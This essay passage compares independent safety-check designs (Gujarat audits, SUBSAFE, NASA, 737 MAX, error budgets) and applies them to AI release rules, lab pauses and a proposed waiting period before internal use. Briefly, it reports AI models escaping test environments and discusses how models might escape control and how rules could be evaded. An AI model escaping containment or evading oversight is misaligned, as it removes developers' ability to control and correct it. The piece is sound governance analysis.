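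For most projects, Meta no longer gives reviewers the power to hold back a launch, partly for speed. It is not known whether the company now catches fewer risks. Protti says it conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If Meta automates 18,000 of them and the system wrongly clears one in 200, 90 risky features get through, and an audit of 500 randomly chosen decisions would find two or three. Human reviewers would also have missed some, so the error rate alone can't show whether automation made the reviews worse. To compare the two, Meta could have people review a random sample of proposals before launch, without seeing the AI's decisions, and publish how many serious risks the people and the AI each missed.

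## Independent authority and audit in other industries

Meta pays the people who review its features, decides how many it needs and can replace them with software. Other industries have tried to protect their checks by giving reviewers a separate employer, budget or chain of command. Some of these arrangements have worked well, but in others the reviewers had little independence in practice.

Five questions help to compare them. For the payment team's refund test, they are:

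- Who sets the standard, such as the rule that no refund may exceed the price?
- Who pays the person who checks it?
- Who can stop the release if the check fails?
- Who can grant a waiver, so that the release goes ahead anyway?
- Who checks the checkers?

If a team's own manager always has the final say over its safety tests, the protection they provide depends on one person who also has to meet the delivery deadline.

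### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

The rules already required auditors to have relevant degrees and to renew their certification every two years. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently saved money by inventing readings.

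Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats, with the least accurate quarter getting 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half getting 52,500.

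Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney gas, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat readings.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
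| Repeated dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

The trial tested all the changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But it can't have been enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, while the best and worst pay differed by only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have made more money by inventing the numbers. Auditors probably also feared losing future work or their certification because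 of the repeat measurements.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that supported the work, reports this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. That slightly overstates the result, because the fall was mainly in water pollution and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight.

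Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to fear an honest audit, because the regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so where readings were slightly above it.

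How far this approach transfers depends on whether someone can repeat the check. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. A judgment about whether a new product is safe is harder to repeat. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in finance. The trial also lasted only two years, so the people repeating the checks had little time to start colluding with the auditors.

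In 2015, Gujarat began using software statewide to assign auditors to plants at random, so neither officials nor auditors choose who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also require double-checks of auditors' work. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national rules of 2025 include random assignment as well. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the national system. The Gujarat trial can't settle that, because it tested a more complete set of reforms in a state whose regulator already punished the worst offenders.

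### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been substandard. Investigators believe that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

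The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office had the final say on the programme's technical requirements, told Congress that three separate parts of the Navy's headquarters share control (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). A technical authority sets the requirements and decides on any waivers. A programme manager builds or repairs the submarine and answers for cost and schedule, but can't excuse a late submarine from a technical requirement. A safety office audits the work. When the programme manager presents a submarine for certification, representatives of the other two must be present and agree, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

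Without written proof, such as test results and signed records of each weld, the Navy won't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Auditors examine a sample of the records and equipment on each submarine. They also inspect the organizations that do the work, including headquarters. Every year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

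Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls the programme "a shining example" and reports nearly fifty years without the loss of a certified submarine.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But many of the early losses involved much cruder boats, and submarine design, navigation and crew training would have improved even without SUBSAFE. There is no comparable fleet without the program to show how much those improvements contributed.

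The programme is also deliberately limited to keeping water out and getting the submarine back to the surface. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor, so SUBSAFE's record does not count the loss of USS *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012. The Navy is also an unusual customer. It pays for the checks, its own sailors suffer if the checks fail, and no competitor can win its business by delivering a less thoroughly tested submarine earlier.

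#### Drift and fraud inside the programme

Even SUBSAFE eroded. A review in the mid-1980s found that staff had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had made the safety office independent only in 1985, more than twenty years after the programme began, and the office's audits helped expose the problem. This is some of the better evidence for SUBSAFE's design, because the Navy noticed and corrected the drift without first losing a certified submarine.

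Written proof can be falsified for years before anyone notices. The head of metallurgy at a foundry that supplied steel castings for submarine hulls falsified test results for 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 batches of steel, about half of those the foundry produced for the Navy, and the parts went into 30 submarines. A laboratory employee found the altered records in 2017. In a separate civil settlement, the Department of Justice alleged that the company's internal controls had been too weak to catch hundreds of false results.

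The paperwork was complete, so checking it was not enough to find the falsified results. If the Navy had independently retested ten randomly chosen batches, it would have had a 99.9 percent chance of picking at least one with a falsified result. The Gujarat researchers used the same kind of check on their auditors, and all their reforms together cost a tentatively estimated 1,300 dollars per plant. The Navy has spent nearly 14 million dollars assessing the risk from the bad steel.

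### Recording what crews do

Airlines can repeat this kind of check on every flight without sending anyone. In flight-data monitoring, a computer compares each flight's recordings with limits the airline has set in advance and flags events such as an overly steep approach or a missing control check. Many airlines remove the pilots' names and let only a trusted colleague contact the crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally promises not to punish pilots using data from programmes it has approved, which makes pilots more willing to accept them.

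The crew at Bedford omitted the control check before 90 percent of takeoffs, yet two audits had found nothing wrong. Checking the data from three random flights would have given a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one omission. However, the data don't show whether the pilots read out the checklist. The data also usually arrive after the flight is over, so monitoring can prevent only later bad takeoffs.

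Experimental evidence on fuel use suggests that pilots respond to such data. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020), in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, randomly gave some Virgin Atlantic captains reports on how often they followed fuel-saving procedures, and gave others both reports and personal targets. Captains with targets followed the procedures more often than those without. Captains who got no reports also seem to have improved once they knew about the study, but the evidence for this is weaker because it compares the same captains before and after. Pilots might respond in the same way to data on safety checks, since these also leave a record of what the pilot did. Showing that this reduces crashes would be much harder, because crashes are so rare.

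### NASA's independent engineers

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA had a safety organization, but the shuttle programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized their silence in the programme's meetings about foam. Leveson writes that safety at NASA was "neither fully independent nor sufficiently influential".

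The board recommended a technical authority outside the programme that would control requirements and waivers, based partly on the Navy's model. Its chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, wanted the change to outlast the shock of the accident. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that he told Congress NASA should not have to rely on managers stepping in at the last moment "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

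NASA gave this authority to individual experts, called technical warrant holders. They did not report to programme managers, and a headquarters fund paid for their work. They could approve or refuse departures from safety requirements, and any dispute with a programme manager went to headquarters. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that, before the first shuttle flight after the accident, some people privately grumbled about how long the risk evaluation was taking. But the chair of the mission's management team thought the engineers would help keep the programme on track.

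The arrangement lasted about a year before a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Programme managers still couldn't change safety requirements. Before a flight, engineers, the programme manager and safety staff each had to certify a different part of the work. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

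The new arrangement had a possible advantage, because engineers who work on the hardware every day may find faults that a lone expert would miss. But it placed the authority within the centres' ordinary management, which also wants its projects to succeed.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could damage it. NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Under NASA's system, their objection reached the top of the agency and was recorded, but they had no power to veto the launch.

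*Discovery* landed safely, and the shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without another loss. This record is only weak evidence that the reforms made the shuttle safer. The programme had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had a 67 percent chance of completing another 22 safely.

### Checking by delegation

Governments and large companies often save money by supervising a contractor's safety process instead of checking the work. Leveson says that investigators blamed a badly managed switch to this approach in a surprisingly large share of recent aerospace accident reports. Sometimes the switch was little more than a cut in staff and budgets.

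In one of her examples, a rocket failed in 1999 and a military satellite was lost. An engineer had typed a number in the flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Quality staff considered such numbers low-risk because they had caused no trouble before, so they checked only that the approval form had the right signatures. A separate team tested the software, but not with the numbers loaded for the flight.

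The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious case of delegation. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. They acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing chose and paid them.

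The US House transportation committee found in its final report of September 2020 that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and was determined to keep to its schedule. It also made its MCAS flight-control software much more powerful during development, without key FAA staff knowing. An international panel of aviation authorities noted in 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing organization of about 1,500.

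Regulators have good reason to delegate, because they can't employ enough specialists to inspect every part of an airliner. Flying also became much safer during the decades when delegation was in use, and inquiries into one disaster can't show how often delegation fails. Having government employees do all the checking wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to individually approve the Boeing employees who do delegated checks and strengthened the rules against interfering with them, but Boeing still pays these employees.

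### Error budgets in software

Software companies rarely have an outside regulator, but they can agree on a stopping rule before they are under pressure to release. Google popularized one such rule, the error budget, in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The company sets a reliability target for a service, and the number of failures the target allows is the budget. If an online shop handles a million refund requests in four weeks and its target is for 99.9 percent to succeed, its budget is 1,000 failures. The payment team can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once the team has used up the budget, it may release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

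The rule makes the later argument easier because the team has already agreed on the response, and a count of failures triggers it. Under Google's sample policy, disputes go to a senior executive. A payment team that wanted an exception would have to ask for one openly.

The budget works best for frequent failures that do limited harm. If fifty customers were each refunded twice, that would use only 5 percent of the budget, even if the mistake cost the shop a lot of money. A rare disaster doesn't use up the budget gradually, so the team gets no warning from it. The team might also exclude awkward failures from the count or lower its target. Lowering the target from 99.9 to 99.5 percent would raise the number of permitted failures from 1,000 to 5,000.

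The idea of an error budget is plausible and many engineers find it useful, but no controlled study appears to have measured its effect on reliability. Google's books explain how to run an error budget but don't compare similar teams with and without one.

### Which designs have the best evidence

In each of these designs except the error budget, someone outside the group under inspection sets the standard. The other four answers vary more.

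| Design | Who pays the checker | Who can stop the release | Who grants waivers | Who checks the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A central fund | The regulator, by closing the plant | Not part of the audit | Engineering colleges |
| SUBSAFE | The Navy | Any of three offices | The technical authority | Auditors, who also inspect headquarters |
| Flight-data monitoring | The airline | Nobody, as the flight is over | Nobody | The regulator, if it approves the programme |
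| NASA's warrant holders | A headquarters fund | Headquarters, in a dispute | The warrant holders | The chief engineer, who appointed them |
| 737 MAX certification | Boeing, for delegated work | The FAA | The FAA | A small FAA office |
| Error budget | The company | Managers, under the agreed rule | A senior executive | Usually nobody outside the company |

The Gujarat trial provides the strongest evidence, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the more honest reports. Its evidence on pollution is good but less precise. SUBSAFE comes next, with a long safety record but no control group. Flight-data monitoring is an excellent way to measure what crews do, but the experiment on its effects concerned fuel use rather than safety. The NASA and Boeing inquiries explain in detail how checks can fail but provide much weaker evidence about what would have worked, and error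 budgets have the weakest evidence of the group.

In both Gujarat and the Navy, the people under pressure to deliver couldn't choose a lenient checker or excuse themselves from a requirement. Someone also inspected a sample of the actual work, though the Navy relied too much on its suppliers' paperwork. After a bad result, a plant could lose its electricity or a submarine could be kept in port. NASA's engineers had a separate budget for a while but no final veto, and the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but knew too little about MCAS to see why it should.

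The payment team could copy some of this with little extra work by having a colleague from another department repeat a random fifth of its release checks, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But if the team's own manager can still release the software after a bad result, the repeated checks may only produce a more accurate record of faults that still reach customers.

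## Release conditions and outside checks for AI models

Like the payment team's manager, most AI developers can decide for themselves whether to release a model, even if outside testers find it dangerous. The European Union has been able to overrule that decision since August 2026. In the United States, California requires developers to describe their tests, and New York soon will.

### The European code and its enforcement

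The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refused, such as Meta, have to show this another way.

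The Code calls for much of what outside testers have complained of lacking. Evaluators should get enough computing power, information about the model and, where appropriate, a version without its usual safeguards. Its guidance is that at least 20 business days for testing "is appropriate for most systemic risks", as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

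Twenty business days is long by recent standards. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. This was apparently the longest documented access among the recent models that *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* covers. METR actively worked on the evaluation for only about three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the release. The 20-day period is guidance, described as "appropriate for most", so a developer can argue that a particular test needs less time.

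Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether an exception applies, but it must justify itself to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable under criteria it writes itself.

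The Act gives the Code its force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it will usually act after people have started using the model. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

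### State laws and a federal accord

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and they can be penalized for not following it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing or set a minimum time for it. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

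California's maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. OpenAI took in 6.7 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At that rate, it takes in 1 million dollars in about 20 minutes, and an EU fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about 800 million dollars. Bad publicity might cost a developer more than California's fine, but the fine itself is a minor risk for a company with a big launch at stake.

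New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended law does not include the ban. It mostly requires disclosure, although developers will have only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

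No federal law requires developers to test a model before release. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarizes part of the message as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

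The federal government can still delay a release by other means. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the government used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable. Export controls can block a model more firmly than anything in SB 53, but they weren't written to set testing requirements, so a developer can't know in advance which test results would satisfy the government.

### Who can stop a release?

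The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' fees, but they still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Private evaluators and the assessors now embedded in some companies need the same permission.

The five questions about the payment team's refund test have these answers for AI models in December 2026:

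| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who pays the checker | Who can stop the release | Who grants waivers | Who checks the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Code in outline, the developer in detail | The developer, or the EU for its own evaluations | The developer, or the Commission, usually afterwards | The developer, which must explain itself | The AI Office |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January | The developer | The developer, if it hires one | The developer | The developer, by revising its framework | Nobody routinely |
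| White House Accord | The companies, in detail | The companies | The companies | The companies | Company boards |
| Government institutes | The institute, for its own tests | Taxpayers | The developer | The developer | The institute's government |
| Private evaluators | The evaluator, within agreed terms | Donors or the developer | The developer | The developer | Anyone who reads their reports |

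The US Navy lets any of three offices stop a submarine before it sails. In the table, only the Commission has comparable power over a developer. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Anthropic's comparison of its outside evaluators with bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do.

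Karpf is right about the power to stop a release, but an evaluator without it can still do some good, because its findings can embarrass a company or prompt a government to act. Its influence then depends on whether it can publish unwelcome results, and OpenAI's right to remove confidential information limits its ability to do so.

### Laboratories that slowed down

Developers have sometimes slowed down without an outsider forcing them to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to deploy. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI used the pause to tighten and test its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement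 learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News).

Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases, though he still expected to release a new model soon. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The company paused even though, as Liu notes, investors were already disappointed with its growth, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. But a break-in at another company had already made the danger hard to ignore. According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment in late September and paused training again.

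Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's pause that a developer can slow down before something goes wrong. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

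#### How much time the measures buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay stops one large training run but not research, so Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods on a smaller scale and start the run in January with a better plan than they had in November.

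Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may give a competitor time to win customers yet barely postpone dangerous capabilities, so its value for safety depends mainly on what Anthropic's staff do with the time.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that maintaining it at Anthropic would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The two results are broadly similar, but both come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in that model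 would affect both.

#### Can the companies change their minds?

OpenAI and Anthropic can each reverse every one of these measures alone. They differ in how easily outsiders could tell.

| Measure | When it ends | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Already over for some of the work | Training records |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | When OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards | Training records |
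| Anthropic's pretraining delay | January at the earliest | Training records |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | When Anthropic is satisfied with its filters | Anyone can see a release |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | After 14 days for each model, while the experiment lasts | Records of when staff first used the model |

A condition is easiest to relax under pressure when the company itself judges whether it has been met. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post that seems to be about an earlier pause than the one in August, calls OpenAI's rule for resuming circular because OpenAI must first specify safeguards that meet a Critical standard it has never published. Even if its Safety and Security Committee followed the procedure perfectly, outsiders would learn little.

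Outsiders also can't easily tell a pause from a gap in the schedule. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. SB 53 makes exposure more likely because it protects some employees who report serious dangers. It also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it might penalize Anthropic for inventing a delay, but not for ending a real one early.

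In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field. A shared rule would reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting, because a company that waits would know that its competitors are waiting too.

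### A minimum testing period before internal use

A rule about public release can come too late because a model can do harm before its release, which is the reason Hobbhahn gave for testing early. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also warned that staff could misuse an unreleased model and that someone could steal it. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", Gioino reports. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to delay that use.

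annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed wait. A developer would file a hash of each new checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm that the developer is using the version it registered without ever holding the model. For the next 10 days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Legislators might later extend the wait to as much as 90 days, since some faults appear only when a model works for a long time or alongside many copies of itself.

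The rule would cover a family of models once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This would prevent a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. If "substantially" meant 10 percent on some measure, three successive improvements of 4 percent would compound to 12.5 percent and trigger the rule. Training could continue during the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and the body that sets the standard would then confirm or revoke the decision.

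A fixed period removes one reason to hurry, because a developer that can't use the model before the tenth day gains nothing by finishing the tests on the third. Outsiders also set the number of days, so it wouldn't fall after a busy month, as the standard at the British bank did.

There are several ways around the purpose of the rule, though:

- The rule fixes the wait more firmly than the amount of testing. A developer could file a new checkpoint every day, and from the eleventh day it would always have one that was ready to use. Ten others would be in testing at any time, and a team that can examine only one of them thoroughly would have to skim the rest.
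- The hash covers only the weights. Better software around the same model can greatly raise what it can do, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6, without starting a new wait.
- Somebody has to measure whether a model is substantially more capable. If it is the developer, a saturated test or a lenient reading could keep the model outside the rule.
- Staff might describe ordinary research as safety testing, and the two overlap enough that an auditor would struggle to object.

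The rule could also discourage developers from fixing the faults that testers find. Suppose testers find a fault on day eight and the developer retrains the model to correct it. The corrected version has different weights, so it needs a new hash and another ten-day wait. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to call the fault minor, or to patch the surrounding software instead of retraining the model. A shorter wait for small corrections would help, but the developer would then have an incentive to describe every change as small.

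The main drawback is slower research, including safety research that needs the newest model for more than testing. Gould and Bostock suggest that the slowdown would be limited, because staff could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. For the same reason, a wait would have a limited effect on the pace of the whole field. They estimate that even a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 126 days. This limitation matters less if the goal is to guarantee testers ten days.

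#### Competing proposals

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. His outline also requires testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could block a release, or even internal training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In the table's terms, this would move the power to stop a release from the company to the government. Lifland agrees that the government should have that power but expects its judgments to be disputed because so little is known about measuring these risks.

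Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a model be public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Public use can expose faults quickly, as it did with GPT-4o, whose sycophancy was an obvious problem within days. But by the time Patel wrote, Anthropic had held back at least one model from general release because of the risk of misuse. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have to release such a model before using it in research, which would create a new reason to release early. *Beware delaying public deployment* takes the middle position that holding back public release makes sense only if the developer also delays development and internal use.

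### Auditing without agreed standards

Most of these proposals rely on auditors. Cotra finds most safety claims too vague to verify and objects that auditors do not yet have enough to audit. Experts would also have to agree on what counts as adequate safety before anyone could certify it. A good score on an alignment test is not enough to show that a model is adequately safe, because the company's training may have taught the model to do well on that kind of test.

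Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about how a model might escape control, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Researchers elsewhere could then check the evaluators' work, at least in part. This would make it harder for developers to hire lenient evaluators without being noticed, and competitors could copy methods that work. Evaluators can't publish everything, because they have to protect trade secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra offers as an example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

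Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects auditing without standards to do active harm. In the system he criticizes, a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgments while under strong pressure to approve. The company could then carry on as before with what he calls "a stamp of approval". AI auditing has no equivalent of Gujarat's legal limit for dust, so two auditors could honestly disagree about a model's risk.

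The objection is weaker for questions of fact. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI then extended its coverage. The testers didn't need an industry standard, because they could test whether the system did what it was supposed to do. An auditor can similarly confirm the date on a hash, the number of days testers had, or whether a company ran a test it had promised. These checks don't establish that a model is safe, but they would catch a hurried company quietly doing less than it said it would.

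The European Commission will face the same difficulty when it uses its new powers. It can show fairly easily that a developer skipped an evaluation or gave outsiders three days instead of twenty, but it will have much more trouble showing that a developer was wrong to call a risk acceptable, especially when the developer wrote the criteria.
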